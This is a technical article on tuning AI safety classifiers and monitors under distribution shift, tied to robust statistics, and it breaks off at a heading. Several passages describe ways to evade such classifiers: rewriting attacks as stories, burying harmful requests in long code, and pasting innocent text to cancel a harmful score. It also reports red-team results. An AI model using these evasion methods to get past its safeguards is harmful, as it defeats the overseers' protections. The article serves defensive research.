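# Tuning Safety Classifiers: Accuracy versus Robustness under Distribution Shift

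## What safety classifiers decide and how their inputs change

A safety classifier is a model that scores what a user sends to an AI system, or what the system sends back, for harm, and triggers an action when the score is high. Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, run these classifiers alongside the model to keep it from helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. An alternative is to train the model itself to refuse, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) judge current training methods not robust enough for that. Their paper, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describes the classifiers Google DeepMind built for its Gemini models.

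Developers train a safety classifier on labelled examples and then run it on unlabelled traffic. The traffic never matches the examples exactly, and this difference is called distribution shift. It causes most of the difficulty in tuning a safety classifier. The version that performs best on familiar data can fail badly on later traffic, and protecting against that failure usually means some loss of accuracy or some extra false alarms in ordinary use.

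### From score to action

In the simplest design, the classifier gives each request a score between 0 and 1, and any score above a threshold chosen by the operator triggers an action. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes classifiers that run on every request to its Claude Fable models and check files, search results and stored memory as well as the user's latest message. The action varies. A flagged biology question goes to a less capable model (a fallback), or the conversation pauses if the user has turned off automatic switching. An attempt to extract the model's hidden reasoning is blocked. The choice of action matters for tuning because a false alarm does less harm when the user still gets a slightly weaker answer than when they get none, so an operator using a fallback can tolerate more false alarms.

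One of the three common kinds of classifier is the guard model, a language model that is separate from the one it protects and has been trained further on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. Meta's Llama Guard is a widely used family. Guard models of this sort learn a fixed list of harm categories, and *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) points out that they need retraining when the list changes.

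A prompted language model needs no special training. The operator gives a general-purpose model a written instruction followed by the request, and the model returns a verdict. In the version that Kramár and colleagues tested, the verdict came without a score, so the operator had no threshold to adjust. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard falls between specially trained classifiers and prompted models, because OpenAI trained it to reason from whatever policy the operator supplies at the time of use. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform it, according to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), and it is too slow to screen everything. OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to select the content that its own internal equivalent checks.

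A probe is much smaller. While a language model processes text it computes, for each token (a word or piece of a word), a long list of numbers known as activations. A probe takes those numbers, which exist anyway, and computes a score from them at almost no extra cost. The simplest version multiplies each token's activations $x_j$ by a set of learned weights $w$ and averages over the $n$ tokens of the prompt:

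$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j$$

Operators often combine different kinds of classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Anthropic in which a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which combines a probe with a guard model. The first stage can flag liberally because a flag there only triggers a closer look.

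### Counting the errors

At a given threshold, a classifier's false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags, and its recall is the share of harmful items it flags. The miss rate is the share of harmful items it doesn't flag, or one minus recall. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. It runs from the point where the classifier flags nothing to the point where it flags everything, and a better classifier's curve reaches higher recall at low false positive rates. The curve can rise steeply. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports that, on a test of prompts about finance, medicine and law, the guard model Aegis-Guard-D catches 43.5% of harmful prompts at a false positive rate of 1% and 75.4% at 5%.

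The area under the ROC curve summarizes the curve in one number, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for random scoring. The number is convenient but can mislead, because most of the area lies at false positive rates that no operator would accept. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated several of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. They thought an earlier system's 0.38% refusal rate limited its usefulness. At such low rates, only the far left edge of the ROC curve matters, and two classifiers with equal areas can differ greatly there.

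Why so strict? Harmful requests are rare. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, recall is 90% and the false positive rate is 0.1%. A million requests then contain 100 harmful ones, of which the classifier flags 90. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is about 1,000. So 90 flags out of 1,090 are correct, or about 8%. In general, with prevalence $\pi$ (the harmful share of traffic), Bayes' theorem gives

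$$P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{flag}) = \frac{\text{recall}\cdot\pi}{\text{recall}\cdot\pi + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi)}$$

where FPR is the false positive rate. Perfect recall would raise the 8% only to 9%. Cutting the false positive rate tenfold would raise it to 47%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same argument about software that watches computer networks for break-ins. With 20 suspicious records in a million, even a detector that misses nothing needs a false positive rate near 1 in 100,000 before two thirds of its alarms are genuine. Axelsson worried that the person on duty would learn to ignore the alarms. A safety classifier usually acts without anyone on duty, so the cost falls on the users behind the other 1,000 flags.

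An operator therefore has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed attack, and sometimes does so without noticing. When Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds, they gave the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate. If 1 in 10,000 inputs is an attack, and ignoring the other terms in their formula, that weighting treats one missed attack as being as bad as roughly 1,000 false alarms.

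### Four ways the data can change

Let $X$ be a request or response and $Y$ its correct label, harmful or harmless. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) classifies shifts by which parts of the joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ change. The first three rows below follow this scheme. Shift caused by an adversary fits the scheme poorly, so it has a separate row.

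| What changes | Usual name | In symbols | Can a new threshold repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of harm | Prior probability shift | $P(Y)$ moves, $P(X\mid Y)$ holds | Yes |
| Inputs | Covariate shift | $P(X)$ moves, $P(Y\mid X)$ holds | Only if harmful inputs still outscore harmless ones |
| Meaning of the label | Concept shift | $P(Y\mid X)$ moves | Rarely |
| Inputs, on purpose | Adversarial shift | $X$ depends on the classifier | Until the adversary adapts |

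**Prevalence.** Suppose a company opens its coding assistant to anonymous users, and harmful requests rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 but look the same as before. Recall and the false positive rate don't change, because recall depends only on how harmful items score, and the false positive rate only on how harmless items score. The share of flags that are correct rises from 8% to 47%. The operator may now want a different point on the same ROC curve, and can reach it just by moving the threshold.

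The scores also need a correction if anyone reads them as probabilities. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes the standard correction, which uses Bayes' theorem to replace the old prevalence with the new one.

Li and colleagues trained their guard model on a mixture in which 54.5% of the examples were unsafe. If a classifier trained on such a mixture gives a request a well-calibrated score of 0.99, the same request has only about a 0.8% probability of being harmful in traffic where 1 item in 10,000 is harmful. The correction in *Shift Happens* never changes which of two requests ranks higher, so a new threshold has the same effect. The correction assumes that scores behave like probabilities, but guard models with nearly equal accuracy differ in how well their scores do so. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) finds that LLaDA-Guard and WildGuard are almost equally good at telling harmful from harmless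 text, but that WildGuard's probabilities are less reliable.

Pure prevalence shift is probably uncommon. It requires $P(X\mid Y)$ to stay the same, which González and colleagues warn is hard to verify in practice. This condition can fail when one kind of harm, such as coded abuse, grows while the traffic as a whole hardly changes, as *DriftGuard* (2026) describes for toxic comment moderation. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of plain attacks and 40% of coded ones. If coded attacks go from a tenth of all attacks to half, recall drops from about 90% to about 68%, even though the detection rate for each kind of attack is unchanged.

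Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, most of it harmless computer code with a harmful request somewhere inside. An attention probe, which weights tokens by learned relevance, missed 9.98% of short attacks and 87.88% of long ones. A probe that averages scores across all tokens missed 99.13% of the long ones, because a few harmful tokens barely change the average of a very long prompt. For example, if 20 harmful tokens score +10 each and 899,980 harmless ones score −1 each, the average is −0.9998, compared with −1 for an entirely harmless prompt.

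A threshold between those two numbers would work only in principle, because the scores of long harmless prompts differ from one another by far more than 0.0002, and the same threshold would flag many short harmless prompts. Whether a new threshold can undo a shift depends on how the shift affects the ranking of scores. A new threshold can fully correct a shift that lowers every score by the same amount, but no threshold can separate harmful from harmless prompts once their scores have mixed.

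Inputs also change when AI systems look up documents and paste them into the request before the model answers, as many do. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) added harmless Wikipedia passages to 6,795 harmful queries and compared the verdicts of five models before and after. About 11% of the verdicts on queries flipped, and 72% of those flips went from right to wrong. Adding a single passage was enough to cause most of the effect.

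An operator needs labels to tell which of these shifts is under way, because different shifts can change the number of flags by the same amount. In the base-rate example, the classifier flags 0.11% of traffic. If that rises to 0.21%, harmful requests may have become twelve times as common, or a new type of harmless prompt may have doubled the false positive rate.

**Meaning of the label.** In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed what its biology classifier for Claude Fable 5 should flag. At launch the classifier had blocked almost all biology questions, including probably harmless ones as a safety margin. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the rules, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier. Raising the threshold would have been quicker, but it would have released the lowest-scoring blocked requests first, whatever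 their topic. A high-scoring question about a lab result would have stayed blocked while a lower-scoring virology question went through. Changing the threshold can implement a new policy only when that policy is stricter or looser along the scale the classifier already measures.

Models that take the policy as text have so far only partly escaped this problem. Li and colleagues took unsafe examples and deleted from the policy only the rule that each one broke, which made "safe" the correct verdict. The general-purpose model Qwen3-4B changed its verdict accordingly in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model built to follow supplied policies, did so in only 36%, which suggests that it relies more on what it has learned to treat as harmful than on the rules it is given. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) builds a similar test for images and gives credit only if a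 model judges the same image correctly under two conflicting policies. A fix that takes fewer resources than retraining may exist. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a small layer that estimates where the classifier's verdicts depart from the operator's policy. In the best case, the layer caught 81% of the unsafe content that the classifier had missed.

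**Adversaries.** Unlike the sources of shift described so far, an adversary deliberately looks for inputs on which the classifier fails. Kramár and colleagues had a language model rewrite short attacks as stories, and the miss rate of the probe they selected for further work rose from 8.58% to 42.46%. That was one round of rewriting, with no feedback from the probe. An attacker who can see which attempts succeed can keep going, and Kramár and colleagues concede that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of such adaptive attacks. Lowering the threshold catches more existing attacks and makes new ones harder to find, but when attackers adapt, recall on a fixed set of old attacks does not predict recall on new ones. Cunningham and colleagues instead measure how much effort attackers need to find a weakness. Their hired attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries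 against an older system, and 2 in 226,000 against one that judged each response together with its request.

### The choice

Kramár and colleagues' results also contain a small version of the problem that every operator faces. Beside the attention probe that missed 87.88% of long attacks, they tested one that scores short stretches of text separately and keeps the highest score. It missed 3.03% of the long attacks and 8.58% of the short ones. On ordinary short traffic, however, it flagged 0.7% of harmless prompts, against 0.3% for the plain attention probe. (They give no error bars for these individual rates, so the gap of 0.4 points is a rough figure.)

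In a million requests that include 100 attacks, where all the harmless requests are short, the second probe raises about 4,000 more false alarms than the plain probe. If every attack is also short, it catches one or two more attacks, with nearly 2,900 extra false alarms for each. If half the attacks are long, it catches 43 more, with about 93 extra false alarms for each. If one missed attack counts as much as 1,000 false alarms, the second probe becomes the better choice once about 3% of attacks are long. That threshold would be higher if some harmless prompts were long, because the second probe flagged 1.23% of long harmless prompts in the test and the plain probe flagged none.

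The operator can measure the 4,000 false alarms before release, but not the future share of long attacks, which attackers can influence. Should an operator choose the classifier that performs best on familiar data or one that loses less performance when the data change, and how much performance on familiar data should it give up for that robustness?

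## What protection against bad data costs in classical statistics

Statisticians once argued over a simpler version of this choice, which was how to measure the spread of a set of readings. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, while the mean absolute deviation is the average distance. The astronomer Arthur Eddington recommended the mean absolute deviation in 1914. Ronald Fisher replied in 1920 that it is only about 88% as efficient as the standard deviation on normally distributed data. Efficiency is the variance of the best possible estimator on clean data divided by the variance of the one in use, so an 88% efficient estimator needs about 114 readings to match what the best one achieves with 100.

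Fisher's calculation was right, but in 1960 John Tukey showed how little it takes to reverse the ranking. Tukey supposed that a small fraction ε of the readings comes from a normal distribution with the same centre and three times the spread. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, puts the crossover at ε = 0.0018. Beyond that point, with fewer than 2 wide readings in 1,000, the mean absolute deviation is the more precise measure. The reason is that the precision of the standard deviation depends on the fourth powers of the readings, and a reading with triple the spread adds on average 81 times as much there as a clean one. In large samples, the efficiency of the mean absolute deviation relative to the standard deviation is

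$$\frac{\tfrac14\left[\dfrac{3(1+80\varepsilon)}{(1+8\varepsilon)^2}-1\right]}{\dfrac{\pi(1+8\varepsilon)}{2(1+2\varepsilon)^2}-1}$$

which equals 0.88 at ε = 0, 1.44 at 1% contamination and 2.03 at 5%.

Nobody would notice the contamination at the crossover, because it raises the expected number of readings more than three standard deviations out from just 2.7 to 3.3 per 1,000. Real data are usually much more contaminated. Hampel collected error rates of about 10% for engineering data, 8–12% for medical records in one clinic and 5–7% for seismograph readings. Huber's *On the Non-Optimality of Optimal Procedures* (2009) gives 1–10% as the typical range.

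### Premium and protection

Also in 1960, Frank Anscombe argued in *Rejection of Outliers* that a rule for discarding suspicious readings is like fire insurance. Statisticians had long judged such rules by how often they discard good readings. Anscombe instead compared the rule's premium with the protection it gives. The premium is the percentage by which the rule increases the variance of the estimate when every reading is good, and the protection is the reduction in error when some readings are bad. For Kramár and colleagues' two probes, the premium is the extra false alarms from the second probe, and the protection is the extra long attacks it catches.

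Anscombe's premiums were small. For a large sample with a known standard deviation σ, a premium of 2% corresponds to a rule that discards any reading more than 3.14σ from the average. The rule discards about 1 good reading in 600. It protects well against errors of about 5.1σ or more, but an error of 3.14σ still has an even chance of getting through. With a premium of 1%, good protection starts at 5.4σ, so doubling the premium to 2% lowers that point by only about 0.3σ.

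Protection gets worse when the analysis has to estimate many quantities from the same data, because the fit shifts towards a bad reading and makes the error harder to detect. If the number of fitted quantities is four fifths of the number of observations, a rule with a 2% premium protects well only against errors of about 12.8σ or more. Not knowing σ in advance can weaken protection even further. With three readings and σ unknown, an error must reach about 79σ before the rule has an even chance of catching it, and Anscombe called that version of the rule "utterly useless and absurd".

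A householder also wants to know how likely a fire is, but Anscombe thought this hardly matters when the premium is moderate and the protection is good. That is reasonable for a premium of 2%. The operator choosing between the two probes faces a false positive rate that more than doubles, so they have to consider how common long attacks will be. Anscombe also assumed that the cause of one bad reading doesn't affect the others, but an attacker who finds a trick that works will use it again.

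### The mean, the median and Huber's estimator

In 1964 Huber, in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, gave bad data a general form that statisticians still use. The data follow the distribution

$$F = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Phi + \varepsilon H$$

where Φ is the normal distribution and H is an unknown source of bad readings. This is the contamination model. Tukey's example is the special case in which H is a normal distribution with triple the spread.

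Efficiency measures performance only at ε = 0, so Hampel added two measures of what happens when bad data arrive. The influence function (Hampel's "influence curve") gives the effect of a tiny amount of contamination at a point $x$ on an estimator $T$:

$$IF(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)F+\varepsilon\delta_x\big)-T(F)}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\delta_x$ puts all its probability on $x$. Adding one reading at $x$ to a sample of $n$ shifts the estimate by roughly $IF(x)/n$. For the mean, the influence function is $x-\mu$, where μ is the true centre, so it grows without limit. For the median of normal data it is never more than about 1.25σ in either direction, however wild the reading.

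The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of bad data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far off. One bad reading can do this to the mean, so its breakdown point is essentially zero. The median has a breakdown point of one half, the highest any sensible estimator can reach, because once more than half the data can be bad, there is no way to tell which part is good. But on clean normal data the median's variance is π/2 times that of the mean, which makes it only 64% efficient. The median therefore needs about 57% more readings to match the mean's precision.

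Hampel illustrates the difference with a data set that textbooks had copied for decades as an example of normally distributed data. It records how many more hours ten patients slept on one drug than on another. Nine of the differences lie between 0 and 2.4 hours, and the tenth is 4.6. The mean is 1.58 and the median is 1.30. Without the 4.6, the mean drops to 1.24. A mean that leaves out the two highest and two lowest values is 1.33, and its 95% confidence interval is about half as long as the interval around the ordinary mean.

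Huber's estimator lies between the mean and the median. It is the value $T$ that minimizes $\sum_i \rho(x_i - T)$, where, with distances measured in units of σ,

$$\rho(t)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12 t^2 & |t|\le k\\[2pt] k|t|-\tfrac12k^2 & |t|>k\end{cases}$$

The estimator counts deviations up to $k$ by their squares, as the mean does, and larger ones by their absolute size, as the median does. A reading further than $k$ from the estimate therefore affects it no more than a reading at distance $k$. The estimator approaches the mean as $k$ grows and the median as $k$ shrinks to zero. The standard choice for 95% efficiency is $k = 1.345$. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (Klooster and Nielsen, 2025) writes this constant as $c$.

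Huber proved that for a given ε, one value of $k$ gives the smallest worst-case variance over all symmetric sources of contamination. For an ε of about 5.8%, that value is 1.345. An analyst who accepts a 5% loss of efficiency is therefore protecting against roughly the error rate that Hampel found to be typical. The last column below gives the worst-case variance in large samples at that ε, as a multiple of the mean's variance on clean data.

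| Estimator | Efficiency on clean data | Largest influence of one reading | Breakdown point | Worst variance at ε = 5.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100% | Unlimited | 0 | Unlimited |
| Huber, $k$ = 1.345 | 95% | 1.64σ | 1/2 | 1.29 |
| Median | 64% | 1.25σ | 1/2 | 1.77 |

The median performs worse than Huber's estimator even under contamination. Its extra resistance to single readings doesn't make up for the precision it loses on the 94% of readings that are uncontaminated. The hardest distribution for Huber's estimator is normal in the middle with tails that fall off exponentially. Huber wrote that he had expected much heavier tails. Since the estimator already limits the influence of distant readings, moving them farther out does no further damage.

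### High efficiency with a high breakdown point

Limiting the influence of large deviations is enough when estimating the centre of a set of readings, but it can fail when fitting a line. One bad observation far from the others along the horizontal axis can pull the line so close to itself that its deviation looks small. Statisticians responded with methods such as least median of squares, which chooses the line with the smallest median squared deviation. Its breakdown point is close to one half in large samples, but its error shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size, so halving the error takes eight times as much data instead of four.

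Victor Yohai's 1987 method avoids this loss by working in two stages. The first computes a crude fit with a breakdown point near one half and uses it to estimate the spread of the good data. The second holds that estimate fixed and refines the fit with a more efficient estimator. This stage often uses a function that Tukey proposed, under which a reading's influence rises with its distance from the fit, then falls, and is zero beyond 4.685σ. That cut-off again gives 95% efficiency. Huber's estimator, by contrast, limits the influence of distant outliers but never removes it.

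In *Universally Optimal Robustness-Efficiency Tradeoffs for a General Class of Minimum Divergence Estimators*, Roy, Basu and colleagues (2026) derive the lowest worst-case variance that a broad family of estimators can achieve for any required breakdown point. The setting that achieves this minimum depends on the required breakdown point and the family's other settings, but not on the kind of distribution the analyst is fitting or the form of the contamination.

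Efficiency describes how an estimator performs with no bad data, and the breakdown point is the fraction of bad data at which it fails completely. Klooster and Nielsen object that most real data lie between these extremes, and show that two estimators can score well on both measures and still behave differently at moderate contamination. When the bad readings all lie on one side, the median and Huber's estimator converge to the wrong value as the sample grows, whereas Tukey's estimator converges to the right one as long as the bad readings are far enough from the good ones and not too numerous.

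If σ is known and 10% of the readings lie far out on the right, the median shifts by 0.14σ and Huber's estimator by 0.18σ, while Tukey's doesn't shift. With 1,000 readings, the shift in Huber's estimator is more than four times its random error of about 0.04σ. Someone planting bad data on purpose would put the same share of readings at 3σ instead, where Huber's estimator still shifts by 0.18σ but Tukey's shifts by 0.17σ and loses nearly all of its advantage.

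Klooster and Nielsen also find that the standard robust estimates of spread are wrong under contamination, usually too large. Tukey's estimator needs such an estimate of σ to set its cutoff at 4.685σ.

Maximizing the breakdown point can also do harm. In some experimental designs, Huber explains, a line-fitting method can reach a breakdown point of one half only by trusting values extrapolated from distant observations over those measured on the spot. Small errors in most of the data, such as rounding, can then upset the fit. In *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, Huber (2002) considers it as foolish to insist uncritically on a breakdown point near 50% as to use uncritically a procedure whose breakdown point is below 5%.

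### Many dimensions

A classifier works with many numbers at once, and a probe, for example, may read several thousand activations for each token. If the centre of such data is estimated robustly in the obvious way, by taking the median of each coordinate separately, the errors add up. With 10% contamination on one side, each median shifts by 0.14σ, which is harmless on its own. If the bad observations are off in each of 4,096 coordinates, the combined shift is √4,096 = 64 times as large, or about 9σ.

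*Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2017) gives the general result. With $n$ observations in $p$ dimensions, the worst-case squared error of the coordinate-by-coordinate median is of order $p\cdot\max(1/n,\ \varepsilon^2)$. The best possible order is $\max(p/n,\ \varepsilon^2)$, where the contamination term doesn't grow with dimension. A median that Tukey defined by looking at the data from every direction achieves this, but nobody knows how to compute it efficiently in high dimension, and for decades analysts had no other method that was both this accurate and practical to run.

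Removing observations that lie too far from the centre doesn't solve the problem either. In 4,096 dimensions, a good observation is typically about 64σ from the centre, because small deviations in all the coordinates add up. An adversary can put 10% of the data at that same distance, all in one direction, and move the mean by 6.4σ without any single observation looking odd.

What gives them away is the variance along the direction they share, which is about 370 times what it should be. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, describe a filtering algorithm that uses this fact. For data whose normal spread is known, it works roughly as follows:

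1. Find the direction in which the data vary most.
2. If the variance there is about what clean data would show, stop and average the remaining observations.
3. Otherwise, find a distance along that direction beyond which there are more observations than clean data could produce.
4. Remove the observations beyond it and start again.

The stopping rule is safe because bad data can't move the mean much without also increasing the variance. To shift the mean by δ, a fraction ε of the observations must lie on average about δ/ε away in that direction, which adds roughly δ²/ε to the variance. With 10% bad data, a shift of 1σ adds about 9 to a variance that should be 1. If no direction shows excess variance, the remaining shift must be small, whatever the number of dimensions.

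For data with thin, normal-like tails and known spread, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove an error of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$. If the analyst knows only an upper limit on the variance, the error is of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. At 1% contamination ($\varepsilon = 0.01$), ignoring constants, the error is about 0.02 in the first case and 0.10 in the second. The sharper bound also requires on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ observations, where $d$ is the dimension. For 4,096 dimensions and 10% contamination, that is roughly 400,000 observations, ignoring constants and logarithms.

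A direct implementation of the earlier algorithm often removed no outliers in realistic tests, so Diakonikolas and colleagues had to tune its removal thresholds on data. The tuned algorithm worked in hundreds of dimensions. In one test, they added corrupted records to a genetic data set whose two main directions of variation reproduce a map of Europe. The corrupted records ruined the map, and the tuned algorithm recovered it.

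The analyst rarely knows ε, and a 2026 result shows what that ignorance costs. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, consider an analyst who knows only that contamination is at most 5%. The estimate of the centre can be as accurate as if ε were known. A valid statement of how far off it might be is another matter. When ε is known, the size of the best confidence set is of order $\sqrt{d/n}+\varepsilon$. When it is unknown, the size is of order

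$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\log(n/d)}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}$$

and the first term remains even if the data turn out to be perfectly clean. With 10,000 observations per dimension and clean data, ignoring constants, the two sizes are 0.01 and 0.33. Halving the 0.33 would take 10¹⁶ observations per dimension. The cause is that contaminated data with one centre can look exactly like clean data with another, and the confidence set has to allow for both. Computing the best set also appears infeasible in high dimension, at least for algorithms that work from averages over the data.

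### Bad training data and changed inputs

All of these methods protect an estimate from errors in the data used to compute it. The filtering algorithm assumes that an adversary inspects the sample and replaces a fraction of it before the analyst computes the estimate. For a safety classifier, the equivalent is a training set with wrong labels or planted examples. Developers face this problem, and robust estimation can help with it.

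After release, the classifier's weights stay fixed while its inputs change. Rewriting attacks as stories raised the miss rate of Kramár and colleagues' probe about fivefold, which can happen even when the training data has no errors. Filtering the training set would have removed bad examples but could not have added the missing story-form attacks.

Filtering can even work against the operator. Hampel describes robust estimation as concerned with the bulk of the data, and warns against using it where the extremes are real and matter, as with average income. Harmful requests are often extremes of this kind. If coded attacks make up 1% of the training examples, a filter may discard them as outliers, even though the classifier will need them if such attacks spread.

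The guarantees also assume that most of the data are good. This is reasonable for a training set but not for harmful traffic, because attackers write all of their own requests. A new kind of attack can make up all of the harmful traffic, and recall then depends only on how many of those attacks the classifier catches. An operator can still measure a premium on familiar traffic and a protection on changed traffic, as Anscombe proposed, but can't use the formulas above to work out how much protection a given premium provides. Huber's robust test of 1965 is closer to the operator's problem because it deals with contamination in the data being judged. It limits how much any one observation can affect the decision.

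## Robust tests and worst-case training

Huber's 1965 test decides which of two known distributions, $P_0$ or $P_1$, produced a set of observations when some came from neither. For a safety classifier, $P_0$ could describe harmless conversations and $P_1$ harmful ones. With clean data, the best method is the likelihood ratio test. For each observation, the analyst computes $p_1(x)/p_0(x)$, which is how many times more probable it is under $P_1$ than under $P_0$, then multiplies these ratios together and chooses $P_1$ if the product exceeds a threshold. A single ratio near zero or infinity can ruin the product, as Saha and Ramdas (2024) point out in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*.

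### The clipped likelihood ratio

Huber applied the contamination model to both hypotheses, with the same ε for each, and found that the test with the lowest worst-case error is the likelihood ratio test with each ratio clipped before multiplying. Clipping replaces any ratio above an upper limit $c''$ with $c''$ and any ratio below a lower limit $c'$ with $c'$.

The limits come from the least favourable distributions, the two contaminated distributions that are hardest to tell apart:

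$$q_0=(1-\varepsilon)\max\{p_0,\;p_1/c''\},\qquad q_1=(1-\varepsilon)\max\{p_1,\;c'p_0\}$$

In $q_0$, an adversary has put bad data where observations look most like $P_1$, with just enough of it to bring the ratio down to $c''$. In $q_1$, the bad data lies where observations look most like $P_0$. The bad data must add up to a fraction ε of the total in each case, which gives one equation per limit. Writing $r$ for $p_1/p_0$,

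$$\frac{P_1(r\ge c'')}{c''}-P_0(r\ge c'')=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon},\qquad c'P_0(r\le c')-P_1(r\le c')=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

The ratio $q_1/q_0$ equals the clipped version of $p_1/p_0$, so Huber's test is the ordinary likelihood ratio test for the least favourable pair. The clipping limits do not depend on the number of observations. Gül (2026), in *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing*, explains that a test with this worst-case property for a single observation keeps it for any number. No such test exists under some definitions of a small deviation, including one based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of how much two distributions differ.

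Take two normal distributions with standard deviation 1, $P_0$ centred at 0 and $P_1$ centred at 2. The log of the likelihood ratio is $2x-2$, which is zero at the midpoint $x=1$. By symmetry, the limits on the log ratio are $-b$ and $+b$, where

$$e^{-b}\,\Phi\!\left(1-\tfrac b2\right)-\Phi\!\left(-1-\tfrac b2\right)=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal reading falls below z. Solving for $b$ gives:

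| Contamination ε | Limits on the log ratio | Most that one observation can count |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | ±2.94 | 19 to 1 |
| 5% | ±1.89 | 6.6 to 1 |
| 10% | ±1.38 | 4.0 to 1 |
| 20% | ±0.79 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 40.6% | 0 | 1 to 1 |

At 5%, the test clips every reading below 0.05 or above 1.95, which includes about 55% of good readings. Even so, on clean data the clipped test needs only about 13% more observations than the plain one to reach the same very low error rate.

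Above about 41% contamination, no test beats chance. With one reading and the threshold at 1, clean data lead to the wrong answer 15.9% of the time. If a fraction ε of the data is bad and all of it falls on the wrong side, the error rate becomes $0.159(1-\varepsilon)+\varepsilon$, which reaches one half at ε = 40.6%. More data doesn't help beyond that point, because the same contaminated distribution could have come from either hypothesis. This happens whenever the total variation distance between $P_0$ and $P_1$, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event, is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. Here the distance is 0.683. *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2015) uses the same condition.

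### Adding up evidence over a conversation

Suppose a classifier scores each turn of a conversation separately and adds the log ratios, where positive numbers are evidence of harm. (If the scores are calibrated probabilities, the log ratio is the log-odds of the score minus the log-odds of harm in the training mixture.) In a ten-turn conversation, nine turns have log ratios of +1 and one has a log ratio of −12. The sum is −3, so a classifier with its threshold at zero does not flag the conversation. If each log ratio is clipped at ±1.89, the sum is 9 − 1.89, or about +7, and the classifier flags it.

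A score of −12 means that the turn is about 160,000 times more probable in a harmless conversation than in a harmful one. A model can produce this score by mistake on a strange input, and an attacker can cause it deliberately by pasting in very innocent text. One such turn cancels the other nine unless scores are clipped, in which case the attacker needs five such turns.

Clipping does not improve a classifier that makes one decision from one score. It preserves the order of the scores between the limits, so any threshold in that range flags the same requests as before. A threshold outside the range would make the clipped classifier flag everything or nothing. Clipping therefore matters only when the operator adds up evidence from several tokens, turns or models.

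Adding up evidence also makes stronger guarantees possible. If 5% of harmless requests can be anything, they might all score above the threshold. A classifier that decides from one score then has a worst-case false positive rate of at least 5%, but operators want 0.1% or less. Saha and Ramdas adapt Huber's test so that an operator can check it after every turn. They divide each clipped ratio by a correction, about 1.03 in the example with ε = 5%, and raise the alarm when the product of the corrected ratios reaches $1/\alpha$. The probability of ever flagging a harmless conversation is then at most α, however long it runs, even if an adversary chooses the contamination of each turn after seeing the earlier ones. For α = 0.1%, the logs of the corrected ratios must add up to 6.9, which takes at least four turns that point strongly to harm.

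This guarantee depends on each turn being close to the harmless distribution, given the turns before it. A harmless conversation about an unfamiliar subject can break that condition, because the subject may make every turn look odd.

### Where clipping hurts

With the signs reversed, nine turns score −1 and one scores +12. The plain sum is +3, so the classifier flags the conversation. The clipped sum is about −7, so the conversation passes. If the high-scoring turn contains an entire harmful request, the classifier misses it because clipping reduced the score of the only relevant turn.

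Huber's test assumes that harmful conversations are harmful throughout, apart from a few bad readings. This is reasonable for an attacker who spreads a request over many turns, but wrong for the long prompts in Kramár and colleagues' tests, where a short harmful request sits in a large amount of harmless code. Their probe that keeps the highest score of any stretch of text assumes the opposite, that the harm is concentrated in a short stretch.

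An operator can also use only one of the limits. The upper limit comes from contamination of the harmless data and the lower limit from contamination of the harmful data. The two amounts of contamination needn't be equal, and Gül derives tests with unequal amounts for a closely related model. If the main worry is attackers who add innocent text, the operator can assume that harmless conversations are uncontaminated and drop the upper limit. Clipping only from below gives about +7 for the first conversation and +3 for the second, so the classifier flags both. But one mistaken high score is again enough to flag a harmless conversation.

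### When ε is unknown

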